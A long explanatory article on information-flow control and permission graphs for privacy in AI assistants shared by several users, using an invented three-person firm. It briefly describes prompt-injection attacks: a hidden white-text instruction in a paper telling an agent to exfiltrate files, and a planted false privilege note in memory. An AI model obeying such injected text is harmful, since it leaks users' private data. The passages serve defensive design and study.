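# Information-flow control and permission graphs for privacy in AI assistants shared by several users

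## How a shared assistant mixes people's data

Information-flow control is a computer security method for keeping data away from people who should not have it. A system that uses it attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through every computation, and checks it wherever data leaves the system. Researchers began developing the method in the 1970s for operating systems and programming languages. It is now also used in shared assistants, which are language-model assistants that use common state to serve several users, or one user in sessions with different audiences. Examples include an assistant that answers a whole team in a chat channel and a personal assistant that reads its owner's mail and later replies in a family group. Either can put one person's private data into text that another person reads.

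To prevent this, someone first has to state which transfers are acceptable. A permission graph shows each acceptable transfer as an arrow from a source to a destination, either of which can be a person, file, tool or system. If no arrow runs from a source to a destination, data from that source may not go there.

Research on this problem is recent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one person but came to involve others, and 53 of them dated from 2025 or 2026. The studies yielded 118 distinct cases of risk, most often in firms and other organisations. Some of the people at risk never use the assistant, because a mailbox also contains what other people wrote and a microphone picks up anyone in the room. In one case, two people used the same application in separate sessions, and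 their only connection was a temporary store on the server, called a cache, that did not distinguish between them.

### What the model reads

A language model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next output. Apart from what it learned in training, the model retains nothing between outputs, so the software around it assembles the context each time. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says the context includes the developer's instructions, tools, external data and the message history.

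The history is the simplest of these. The software resends the earlier messages with every turn. When they grow too long, some systems have the model summarise them and continue from the summary, so several people's remarks may remain only as one paragraph in the model's own words. Memory is text the assistant stores after one session and can add to the context of a later one, often short notes the model wrote for itself. In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as a calendar query for Thursday, and the software runs it and adds the result to the context as text.

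Once text from different sources enters the context, the model does not keep it separate. It relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others across the whole context, wherever they came from. For example, a salary figure from a personnel note and the verb in an engineer's question enter the same calculation.

In a shared assistant's context, little more than text formatting separates one person's messages from another's. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software usually lays out a context using a template with three roles: the system (the developer's instructions), the user and the assistant. A template made for groups would give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces the researchers evaluated offered one. They therefore had to put everybody's messages into the single user role and write the names in,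 which they did in three formats: a phrase with "says", a name with a colon, and tags. Models are also trained on examples with one user role, and the later stage that tunes them to human preferences typically reduces those preferences to a single score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that an agent with several people's requests in one context has no reliable internal model of which information belongs to whom.

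A name followed by a colon is also easy to fake, because anyone in the conversation can type it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue more generally that role markers are themselves tokens, which outside text can imitate, and that nothing in the model's input records a passage's origin in a form that nobody can forge. This holds fully for the boundary between one user and another, which is marked only by ordinary text. It is somewhat too strong for the boundary between system and user, where a provider can reserve special tokens that typed text never produces. Models often do keep speakers apart, and better training may make them do so more often, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training on content alone can guarantee it.

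The same weakness makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, and one of them contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to read sensitive files and send them out. With a shared assistant, the instructions can also be hidden in a colleague's message or in shared notes.

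### Three users, four facts

The example from here on is a small invented firm where Ana runs personnel, Ben is an engineer, and Chen is a manager. They share an assistant that holds four facts. Each fact has a label, called a reader set, that lists everyone who may read it.

| Fact | Reader set |
|---|---|
| A planned salary | {Ana, Chen} |
| Ben's medical appointment | {Ben} |
| The office calendar | {Ana, Ben, Chen} |
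| A client's price | {Ben, Chen} |

Nobody in the firm may read all four, yet the assistant can have all four in one context. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on the current audience, meaning everyone who will see the output of that turn. The assistant may use the salary, the calendar and the price to answer Chen in private, but only the calendar if Chen asks the same question in a channel that Ana and Ben also read.

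The most obvious failure is disclosure. Chen asks in the team channel what next year's project will cost, and the assistant, adding up the expenses, quotes the planned salary in front of Ben. Yang and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which a model guards a salary database and receives two requests in the same context. An engineer asks about possible pay cuts, and a personnel director asks for total salary spending. The model has to refuse the engineer and answer the director. Current models sometimes get this wrong, and they do worse as the conversation goes on. Disclosure can also happen indirectly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that when one agent hands work to another in free prose, the second cannot tell what the first included on purpose from what it should have removed, and may pass on both.

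Carry-over takes data from one session into another. On Monday Ben privately asks the assistant to move a design review because of his appointment, and it saves a note. On Tuesday Ana asks who is free on Thursday morning, the software retrieves the note, and Ana learns more than the calendar would have shown. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a household example, in which a cooking assistant stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session. Tests commonly reset the agent between tasks, so they can't detect carry-over.

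Carry-over can happen even when only one person is using the assistant. If Chen discusses the salary alone with the assistant and the next day uses it in a meeting with Ben, the software may correctly recognise Chen and load Chen's notes, but still show them to Ben, who should not see them. Stored information can also be sensitive without looking it. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". The entries look like useful technique, but they may reveal an unpublished line of research to a colleague who asks what the group is working on.

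Contamination occurs when one user's input silently changes another user's answer. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an assistant that queries patient records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The assistant correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year, for which the right answer is 0. The assistant again answers 2. In the paper's experiments, ordinary exchanges like this one, without any attack, changed a later user's result more often than not. At the firm, Ben might tell the assistant to state prices without tax, and Chen might then send the client a figure that is too low.

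No reader set would have stopped that, because Ben's preference is not a secret and Chen may read the price. The problem is that text from Ben affected a matter in which Ben had no say. Security researchers treat this as a question of integrity, which concerns the sources that may influence a result, and distinguish it from confidentiality, which concerns where data may go. A firm that worries about both needs to know where text came from as well as who may see it.

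### Why access control is not enough

Most firms already use access control, which checks that a person or program has permission before allowing it to read a file. These checks "place restrictions on the release of information but not its propagation", as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) write in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field's first three decades. Once a program has legitimately read a file, the check does not limit what the program does with the contents. Restricting access to programs that will not leak would require knowing how information flows through each program, which access control does not track.

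Ben learned the salary from the team channel even though every permission check passed. Chen is allowed to read the salary, and so is the assistant when working for Chen. Chen is allowed to post in the channel, and Ben is allowed to read it. A permission check on a file also doesn't cover new text that the assistant writes. If the assistant writes that the budget leaves room for only one junior hire, that sentence has no permissions of its own, but it may still let Ben work out roughly what the firm plans to pay.

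The firm could instead give each employee a separate assistant that reads only what that employee may read and answers only that employee. Access control would then prevent most of the mixing. This is probably the right choice wherever people do not need shared state, and some makers recommend it for users who distrust each other. But the problem returns when an assistant writes where several people read or keeps a memory for a group, and current products sell those features.

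### Products in 2026 and what they share

OpenAI has tried two forms of shared use in ChatGPT, group chats and shared projects. It has been winding down the group chat pilot. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody can create or join a group chat from July 9, 2026, and existing ones become read-only. Shared projects remain. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, members share the project's chats, files and instructions, and the model can draw on any of it for any member. A shared project cannot use members' memories or custom instructions from outside the project, and no one can turn that restriction off. This prevents carry-over from private sessions, but if Chen pastes a salary into a project chat, it becomes available to Ben, another member, and to anyone who joins later, which can include any logged-in user with the link if the owner allows it.

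Microsoft's Copilot assistant can join group chats in Teams, the company's workplace messaging program, through a feature in public preview. It bases each answer on the data of the person who asked. If everyone in the chat has access to the answer's sources, or the answer draws on the web, it appears immediately. Otherwise, only the asker sees a preview and can approve or reject it. The same step applies to answers that may draw on the asker's personal memory. Of the products here, Copilot comes closest to a flow check because it compares an answer's sources with its audience. But the asker makes the decision and may have no authority over the data. Chen could approve an answer that contains the salary without consulting Ana. If Chen rejects it, the others receive a notice that a response could not be shared, and Ben can guess that the question involved something he isn't allowed to open.

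Claude Tag, which puts Anthropic's model into the channels of the messaging service Slack, is in public beta and separates two kinds of access. A member's own connectors (links to services such as a calendar or mailbox) work only for that member's requests. Connectors that an administrator attaches to a channel work for everyone in it, and Anthropic states that Claude can summarise a document for someone whose own account could not open it. If the firm attached the personnel folder to a channel that includes Ben, he could get its contents by asking Claude. Before results from a personal connector reach the channel, the member can review all of them or only those that an automatic check flags for topics such as pay, health or customer business. The check ignores whether others in the channel have the same access, so it would presumably hold the client's price for review even though Ben is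 allowed to see it, and let through a harmless-looking fact that he is not allowed to see.

Claude Tag stores memory by channel, not by person. Anyone in a channel can read and change its notes, which is convenient but also lets one member's correction change the answers everyone gets. Anthropic keeps notes from one-to-one messages separate. Notes for the whole workspace can come from any public channel, and Claude reads them in every channel, including private ones. When a private channel becomes public, it keeps its notes.

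Self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps, are designed for a single owner. By default, OpenClaw places all direct messages, from every sender and every app, in one session so that the owner can continue a conversation on another device. If Ana, Ben and Chen all write to the same OpenClaw agent, Ben's message about his appointment will be in the history that the model reads when Ana writes. A setting gives each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* recommends it for inboxes with several users. The same documentation distinguishes between who may trigger the agent and whose text reaches the model. By default, the model receives quoted messages and thread history even from people who may not trigger the agent. Claude Tag works similarly. When a member who is barred from using Claude replies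 in a thread, Anthropic lets the reply reach Claude as context, marked as coming from someone who cannot use Claude.

Separate sessions do not make an OpenClaw agent safe for strangers to share. Unless the operator sandboxes the agent or narrows the defaults, its tools can search and read every session on the same gateway (the server that connects the agent to the messaging apps), including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats this as intended behaviour because each gateway is meant for one owner or a team whose members trust each other. It advises everyone else to run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

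## The classical theory: labels, lattices and noninterference

An assistant that reads Ana's salary file and later answers Ben is much like a program that handles a customer's data and may report back to its author. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, used the name "confinement" for running such a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Access control alone could not do this. Lampson pointed out that the customer may never discover a leak, because a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence.

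The program can leak data in several ways. It can store the data and return it when its owner next calls, write it to a file the owner can read, or send a message. It can encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. If the system refuses to open a file that someone else already has open, the program can signal one bit at a time by opening and closing files while the owner tries to open them. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that another program can read the pattern from its own slowdown. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody designed to carry information, covert channels. They overlap with side channels, which are ways of learning data other than by reading the output, but people tend to say "covert" when the signalling is deliberate.

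Lampson concluded that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, and that any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. A shared assistant with memory breaks the first requirement by design. If Ben tells the assistant something on Monday and Ana learns it from the assistant on Tuesday, this is the first leak on Lampson's list, although nobody intended it.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

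In the same years David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers, which hold documents at levels such as unclassified, secret and top secret. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates them in modern notation. Each user has a clearance and each file a classification. Under the simple security property, nobody may read a file classified above their clearance. Under the *-property (pronounced "star property"), an untrusted user or program may not write to a file classified below the level at which it is currently working. Without the second rule, a program with a top-secret clearance could copy a top-secret report into an unclassified file, which everyone could then read without breaking the first rule.

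The levels need not form a single ranking. At Ana's firm, the salary and the client's price are secret from different people, so neither is more secret than the other. The model handles such cases with separate compartments.

The rules have two weaknesses that matter for an assistant. Bell and LaPadula wrote that they were protecting "information containers rather than [...] the information itself", so the rules govern which files a program may open but not what it writes in them. The rules also exempt trusted programs from the *-property, so a firm could satisfy them by declaring its assistant trusted, even though the assistant is the component most likely to put the salary in the wrong place.

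### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, moved attention from files to the data in them. Information flows from a to b, in this model, whenever something about a affects the value of b. The model has a set of labels, a relation written A → B, meaning that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and an operation written A ⊕ B, which gives the label for anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids. If a program computes a result from a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, it must satisfy

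label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

Denning showed that a designer has little freedom in choosing the relation and the operation. Every label must permit a flow to itself, because copying a value onto itself is harmless. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must also hold, because a program could otherwise get around the ban by moving data from A to C through B. (Policies that deliberately let data travel only through a particular intermediary need a different framework.) If data can flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. A relation with these properties is called a partial order.

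The combining operation has to meet two conditions:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B. Combining data never removes a restriction. Suppose a program may not copy a into c but may store a + b there. It can set b to zero and obtain a.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. The combined label is no stricter than it has to be, because a program could copy both values to C separately and combine them there.

An operation that satisfies both conditions is a least upper bound, or join. A finite partial order with a lowest label and a join for every pair of labels is a lattice.

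In one of Denning's examples, a label is a set of topics drawn from medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial data needs both topics in its label, so the join is the union of the two sets. A label can instead be the set of people allowed to read the data. Data with reader set R may go to an audience D only if everyone in D belongs to R, written D ⊆ R. Someone may read a combination only if they may read every part, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection.

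| Data combined | Reader sets | Join |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and calendar | {Ana, Chen} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chen} | {Ana, Chen} |
| Salary and price | {Ana, Chen} ∩ {Ben, Chen} | {Chen} |
| Appointment and price | {Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chen} | {Ben} |
| Salary and appointment | {Ana, Chen} ∩ {Ben} | { } |

Three people give eight possible reader sets, from everyone at the bottom of the lattice to nobody at the top. A project estimate that uses both the salary and the price may go only to Chen. It may not go to the team channel, whose audience is {Ana, Ben, Chen}, or to Ana, even though she set the salary. The software can check an audience with one comparison, however many facts went into the estimate, because an audience is contained in every fact's reader set exactly when it is contained in the intersection of those sets.

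### Noninterference

A lattice tells a designer which flows to forbid. It doesn't provide a way of telling whether a running system has prevented them. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition that depends only on what people do and what they see. They modelled a system as a machine that receives commands from users, changes state after each one, and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and let wᵤ be what user u sees after the machine has processed w. Let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

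wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In other words, deleting everything G did would change nothing that anyone in G′ can see. Suppose the commands that create and change a file must not interfere with Ben, and the file did not exist at the start. The system must then always report to Ben that the file does not exist, even after others have created or changed it. Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of such requirements. In this form, the military policy requires that users at or above any given level never interfere with users below it.

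Applied to all of Ben's commands, the definition would forbid Ben to move a meeting that Ana can see. An assistant needs a version that varies only the secret, and Sabelfeld and Myers give the standard form of it for programs. Write s₁ =_L s₂ when two starting states agree on everything the outsider may know, and x ≈_L y when the outsider cannot tell two behaviours apart. A program C is secure if

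for all s₁ and s₂, s₁ =_L s₂ implies C(s₁) ≈_L C(s₂).

This amounts to a test with two runs. A tester sets the planned salary to 60,000, has Ben ask whether the team can hire next year, and records everything Ben sees. The tester then resets the system, changes only the salary, to 90,000, and has Ben ask again. If the first reply is that the team has room for two junior hires and the second is that it has room for one, information about the salary has leaked, although neither reply contains the figure.

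Because the definition covers every pair of starting states, one pair with different outputs is enough to prove a leak. Matching outputs from one pair prove little, since the reply might change only when the salary passes 100,000. The log of a single conversation cannot establish noninterference either, because it does not record what the assistant would have written had the secret been different.

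According to lecture slides from Purdue University, noninterference is stricter than the Bell–LaPadula rules, which do not stop covert channels, but looser in that it lets a low-level user copy one high-level file to another. For example, Ben could have the assistant move a personnel document that he is not allowed to read, provided that nothing he sees afterwards depends on its contents, whereas an access rule would normally block the request.

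Goguen and Meseguer left out an important problem, which is that someone may work out a secret by combining facts they are allowed to know. If Ben may read both the total wage bill and every current salary, he can subtract the salaries from the total to find what the firm has set aside for the new post. This violates no label, and intersecting the reader sets of the facts he used does not prevent it, because Ben is in all of them. Whoever writes the policy has to notice such combinations and restrict one of the facts.

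### When the output is random

A language model normally chooses each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others. Two replies can therefore differ even if the salary has not changed, and simply comparing them would produce false reports of leaks.

Comparing only the sets of possible outputs is too weak a way to allow for randomness, as an example from Sabelfeld and Myers shows. A program holds a secret four-digit PIN. It sometimes prints the PIN and otherwise prints a random four-digit number. Any four-digit number can appear whatever the PIN is, so the set of possible outputs never changes. But if the program prints the PIN one time in ten, each wrong number appears only about once in 11,000 runs, so anyone who can run the program a few dozen times will know the PIN.

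The probabilistic version of noninterference compares how often each output occurs. For every output o that the outsider might see, it requires

P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂) whenever s₁ =_L s₂.

An assistant might tell Ben that there is money for another hire in 70% of runs when the salary is low and in 40% when it is high. Both answers are possible at either salary, and Ben learns little from one reply, but if he can ask again in fresh sessions, he will soon know whether the salary is low or high.

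Exact equality is hard for a language model to satisfy, because once the salary is in the context, it can shift the probability of every later token, if only slightly. Keeping the salary out of the context removes that influence, although the salary could still affect the reply through the software that assembles the context. Sabelfeld and Myers also describe an approximate version of noninterference, which accepts distributions that differ by at most a small amount. Someone has to choose that amount, and differences that are negligible in one reply may add up over hundreds.

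### The branch that did not run

To enforce these properties, software has to follow data through a computation, which is difficult because data can move without anyone copying it. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program writes a value derived from a secret, from implicit flows, in which the secret decides whether the program writes something else. The statement b := a is an explicit flow from a to b. The following program, which Denning took from J. S. Fenton, has only implicit flows. Let a be a secret that is true if the planned salary is above 80,000, and let Ben be able to read b.

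```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

The program assigns only the constants `true` and `false`, so a tracker that follows only direct copying leaves `b` and `c` public, even though `b` always ends up equal to `a`.

A more careful tracker also notes what the program has tested. Whenever an assignment takes place inside an "if", it adds the label of the condition to the variable. That looks sufficient, and Fenton's program defeats it too:

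| Secret a | After the second line | After the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | c is false and public | b is true and public |
| false | c is true and secret | b is false and public |

When a is true, the second line assigns nothing, so the tracker does not change the label on c. But c is still false because a is true. The third line then tests c, which appears to be public, and sets b. Information about a has reached b because an assignment was skipped, and a tracker that follows only the code that runs will miss this flow.

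A shared assistant can leak in the same way. A filter that searches each reply for the salary figure catches only direct copies, so it would pass the sentence about room for one junior hire. It would also miss the leak if the assistant mentioned the hiring plan only when the salary was low.

### Checking before the run and during it

A compiler can solve Fenton's puzzle because it examines both branches before the program starts. It finds that the second line may assign to c depending on a, so it requires c to be at least as secret as a, whatever the test's result. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the usual mechanism, a program-counter label that records which secrets determined whether the program would reach the current line. Inside the "if", this label includes the label of a. After the "if", it can return to its previous value, since the program reaches the next line in either case.

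Checking in advance also avoids the leaks that can occur when a system blocks flows at run time. Denning illustrated these with a malicious program. Suppose the program holds a secret number x, and the system blocks and logs every forbidden operation. The program can attempt exactly x forbidden operations, and its author can learn x by counting them in the log. A program that has passed the compiler's check has no forbidden flows to block at run time.

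This kind of advance checking, called static analysis, also rejects some harmless programs. A typical analysis rejects a program that writes a secret-dependent value to a public variable and then overwrites it with a constant, even though the final value does not depend on the secret. No analysis can be exact for all programs, because the general problem is undecidable. Static analysis also needs program code to examine. It can cover the software around a language model but not the model's choice of words, which does not come from branches that a programmer wrote.

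A run-time system can avoid the gap in Fenton's example by treating everything a program writes after reading a secret as equally secret, and never lowering that level while the program runs. This still fails if the level is lost between processes. Denning split Fenton's program into two processes, the first of which sets c and the second b. The second starts with no record of the secret, finds c false and apparently public, and leaks a as before. Two sessions of an assistant could leak a secret in the same way. If the first saves a note to the team's memory only when the salary is low, the second can infer from a missing note that the salary is not low, and there is no note for the software to label.

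Cautious labelling can also become too restrictive, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose the firm's assistant labels a whole conversation with the intersection of the reader sets of everything it has read. It first reads the calendar, so the label is {Ana, Ben, Chen}. Opening the salary file reduces the label to {Ana, Chen}, and looking up the client's price reduces it to {Chen}. When the assistant then reads Ben's appointment, the set becomes empty. The assistant may no longer even tell Ben what time the next meeting starts, though the time came from a calendar that everyone can read. For this reason, Sabelfeld and Myers judged purely run-time labelling too restrictive for general use.

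### Labels with several owners

If restrictions only accumulate, someone has to be able to loosen them, and in a military system a central authority does so. A firm whose staff each hold their own secrets has no obvious candidate. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, gave the power to the people the data came from. Their labels list one or more owners, and each owner names the readers to whom they are willing to show the data. In the label

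{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}

the first owner accepts readers r₁ and r₂, and the second accepts r₂ and r₃. Only r₂ has everyone's agreement. Myers and Liskov call the people on whom all owners agree the effective reader set. When a program combines data, the new label keeps every owner from both labels, and where the same owner appears in both, it intersects that owner's two lists of readers.

Suppose Ana owns the salary and Chen owns the client's price. Their labels and the label of an estimate that uses both are:

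- salary: {Ana: Ana, Chen}
- price: {Chen: Ben, Chen}
- estimate: {Ana: Ana, Chen; Chen: Ben, Chen}

The effective reader set of the estimate is still {Chen}, but the longer label also shows whose permission is missing, which a plain reader set of {Chen} would not. Ben is excluded because Ana has not listed him as a reader, and Ana is excluded because Chen has not listed her. If Ana adds Ben to her own list, the effective set grows to {Ben, Chen}.

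Any program may make a label stricter. To loosen a label, a program must act with an owner's authority, and it can change only that owner's list. In the Teams preview, by contrast, the person who asked a question decides whether the group sees the answer. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, Chen's approval would change only Chen's part of the label, so Ana's restriction on the salary would remain.

The same rule lets parties cooperate without trusting each other. In one of the paper's examples, researchers R want to analyse patient records with a statistics package from a company S, which has a confidential database. The records carry the label {R: R, S} and the database {S: S}, so the result carries {R: R, S; S: S} and at first only S may read it. The package has the authority to remove S's restriction, and once it does, the researchers can read the result. S can never publish the patients' data,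 because it is a reader of that data and not an owner. S also doesn't have to open its database to the researchers beforehand, and releases only the final result to them.

The check on data leaving the system works only if the output channel's label matches its real audience. Myers and Liskov give the example of a printer. If several people can pick up its pages, its label must name all of them, or the system will allow leaks. The same issue arises every time someone joins a chat channel.

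In Myers and Liskov's model, a program may process data that its user has no right to read, because the labels still control where the results can go. They suggest that a system might still keep ordinary read checks for very sensitive data, such as passwords, to reduce possible leaks through covert channels. Builders of assistants have another reason to keep these checks, because labels that follow text through a language model are harder to trust than labels that follow variables through a program.

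### Why a password check fails the test

Strict noninterference would forbid much of what people want computers to do. A login program compares a guess with a secret password and reports whether they match. If an outsider guesses "tulip", the program accepts the guess when the stored password is "tulip" and rejects it when the password is "daisy". The outsider sees a difference that depends only on the secret, so the program violates noninterference. A program that gave the same response in both cases would be useless for logging in. Taken literally, the definition also rules out sending encrypted messages over a public network, because the encrypted text depends on the secret message.

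How much a violation matters depends on how much it reveals. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. A single guess reveals roughly 0.0015 bits on average, because it is almost always wrong. Someone with three guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN, but with unlimited guesses they will certainly find it, even though each wrong guess rules out only one value.

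Myers and Liskov use a password checker in their own system as an example. The program reads the password database, and the database's labels would normally pass to the yes-or-no result and keep the client from seeing it. One line of the program, running with the authority of the database's owner, removes that restriction from the result only. The labels would still prevent a programming mistake elsewhere from sending out the password itself. Myers and Liskov accept that an exhaustive search could recover passwords through the checker, and they leave it to the programmer to judge whether leaking one bit per attempt is tolerable.

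The firm often faces this judgement. Ben may have good reason to ask whether his project is within budget, but a truthful answer depends on a salary he isn't allowed to see. Strict noninterference would never let the assistant answer. If Ana permits yes-or-no answers, Ben can still ask whether the budget would cover another 5,000, then another 10,000. He can narrow down the figure much faster than someone guessing a PIN, because each well-chosen question halves the range. A policy that permits such answers therefore has to limit the series of questions as well as each reply.

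### Timing and termination

Whether a program satisfies noninterference also depends on what the definition allows the outsider to observe. For example, a program might loop forever if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise stop without printing anything. Its output never depends on the secret, but anyone who can tell whether it has stopped learns the bit through what is called a termination channel. A timing channel carries information in how long something takes or when it happens. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since a program that never finishes looks just like one that is very slow.

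The most common form of noninterference, called termination-insensitive, ignores runs that never finish. *Language-Based Security* (Chong, 2024) defines the termination-sensitive form, which requires that two runs differing only in the secret either both finish with the same public results or both run forever. Definitions can also include time, but they must then specify how to measure it. Counting computational steps is easy to reason about but, in Chong's view, far removed from reality. An outsider measures wall-clock time, which depends on hardware details that are hard to model.

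| Form of noninterference | What the outsider can observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Termination-insensitive | Public results of runs that finish | Whether a run finishes, and how long it takes |
| Termination-sensitive | Public results and whether the run finishes | How long it takes |
| Timing-sensitive, counted in steps | Both of these and the number of steps | Differences in real time caused by hardware |
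| Probabilistic | How often each public result occurs | Timing, unless the definition adds it |

Sabelfeld and Myers show with a short program how a security guarantee based on counting steps can fail. The program reads one of two variables, depending on a secret, and then always reads the first. Both paths take the same number of steps. But if the program has already read the first variable, the processor has a copy in its cache, a small fast memory, and the last step finishes sooner. On a real machine, the running time can therefore reveal the secret, even though the proof of security is correct for the abstract machine.

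The other classical models have similar gaps, which their papers acknowledge. Denning excluded covert channels such as system load, and Myers and Liskov excluded timing channels and programs that fail to terminate. Neither model therefore guarantees that an assistant's response times won't leak information. If the assistant takes two seconds to answer Ben when no restricted file matches his question, and six when it finds one and removes it, Ben can learn that the file exists. A refusal reveals the same fact, but the ordinary two-run comparison will catch it if the tester counts refusals as output.

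Builders can close a timing channel by making every case take as long as the slowest. For covert channels in general, Lampson similarly proposed that the operating system slow a program down or generate unnecessary disk activity so that the program's behaviour matches a pattern the customer has chosen. Lampson expected this to take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage settle for a limit on how much information can get through.

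## Drawing the permission graph

The firm must decide who may learn what before anyone can test the assistant for leaks. With four facts and three people, it could write a reader set for each fact. But a working assistant handles thousands of items, most of which did not exist when the policy was last considered, so the firm needs rules about sources instead. A permission graph contains these rules, and each new piece of text gets its restrictions from its source.

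### The source permission graph

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the graph for language-model agents. S is the set of all sources, including users, files, tools, databases, system processes and the agent itself. The permissions are a set R of ordered pairs of sources, R ⊆ S × S, and the graph is G = (S, R). S also contains destinations, because a calendar that supplies text at one step can receive it at the next.

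The paper's data-isolation rule applies whenever the agent sends a piece of text x somewhere. Write L(x) for the set of sources that x came from and D for the set of destinations. The agent may send x only if

(s, d) ∈ R for every s in L(x) and every d in D.

A text with three sources and two recipients therefore needs six edges, and one missing edge is enough to block it.

The cooking assistant that stores user A's grocery budget and mentions it to user B breaks this rule. The budget came from A, so L(x) = {user A}, and R contains no edge that would let it reach B. In the paper's working, however, the text is attributed to the node "user A", but the edge checked for starts at a different node, "user A's budget". If A is a single node, the missing edge also stops the assistant from telling B that A will be late for dinner. Giving each kind of information its own node lets the household block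 the budget but allow that message.

Applying the rule to model-written text requires working out L(x), which is itself a hard problem. The graph must also be stored where the model cannot change it. In another of the paper's examples, a malicious document contains the false statement that Alice has temporary administrator privileges for all databases. The agent stores this statement in memory and later behaves as if R contained the corresponding edges. If ordinary software stores the graph and makes the check, a false note in memory cannot add an edge.

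### Which way the arrows point

The paper uses R for two relations that run in opposite directions. It defines an edge (s₁, s₂) as permission for s₁ to "access or influence" s₂, and its example is (user A, calendar A), which lets A open their own calendar. When A does so, data travels from the calendar to A, against the direction of the edge, but in the isolation rule data travels in the same direction as the edge.

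Confusing read permissions with information flows can reverse a policy. Suppose the firm records Ben's permission to read the office calendar as (Ben, calendar). The isolation rule would stop the calendar's contents from reaching Ben, because there is no edge (calendar, Ben). It would also let Ben's medical appointment go into a calendar that everyone reads.

A builder can avoid this by keeping two relations, one for access and one for flow. Permission to read a file adds a flow edge from the file to the reader, and permission to write to it adds one from the writer to the file. From here on, an arrow means that data may flow from its tail to its head. The builder still needs the access relation to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own wide permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If Ben asks for all employee salaries, the software should check whether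 Ben may open the personnel database, not only whether the assistant may.

The second difficulty is in the formula that combines the paper's four security conditions. In one condition, x stands for the inputs that acted as instructions. The isolation condition reuses L(x), so it seems to check the source of the instructions instead of the source of the outgoing text. If Chen asks for a cost summary in the team channel and the assistant includes the planned salary, the check passes because the instruction came from Chen, who is allowed to post there. Checking the summary itself would find the salary, which Ben isn't allowed to see. This is probably a slip in notation, since the paper's prose applies the rule to the text being sent. A cautious builder might still check both, because a message can reveal something about the request that caused it.

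The framework also assumes that one agent acts for one authenticated user. According to the paper, it does not fully cover agents that serve several people with different permissions, and R would need to be extended to represent delegation. A shared assistant can still use the isolation rule, with the whole current audience as D. Its builder has to decide separately whose instructions count when Ana, Ben and Chen are all in the conversation.

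### Why the graph is not a lattice

In Denning's lattice, if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. People often want permissions that don't chain this way. Suppose Ben negotiated the client's price. Ben may share information with Chen, and Chen with Ana, but the price may not reach Ana because it came from Ben. The graph has arrows from Ben to Chen and from Chen to Ana, but none from Ben to Ana.

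On Monday the assistant puts Ben's price into a project summary for Chen. On Tuesday Chen asks it to send Ana a staffing plan, and the assistant uses the summary to write the plan. Whether the software lets the plan go to Ana depends on if it checks the last sender of the information or its origin.

| Transfer | Checking the last sender | Checking every origin |
|---|---|---|
| Summary to Chen | Ben → Chen exists, so it passes | Ben → Chen exists, so it passes |
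| Plan to Ana | Chen → Ana exists, so it passes | Ben → Ana is missing, so the software blocks it |

*Nontransitive Policies Transpiled* (Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2021) traces the disagreement with Denning to what happens to a label when data moves. In the lattice model, data that moves to a new level effectively loses its original classification. Once the price is in Chen's summary, it counts as Chen's data, so it would be inconsistent to forbid it from going where Chen's data may go. If the label still records where the price came from, the inconsistency disappears. The paper gives the example of a social network whose users let friends see their data but not friends of friends.

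The problem is worst when labels are coarse. If every sentence had its own well-chosen label, Chen could mark the price and the staffing plan differently, and a lattice would be enough. If everything in Chen's account has the same label, a transitive policy lets Ben's information reach everyone Chen may share with. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) makes the same argument about programs built from components, where one component may trust a second without trusting every component the second communicates with.

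### Two meanings of a missing arrow

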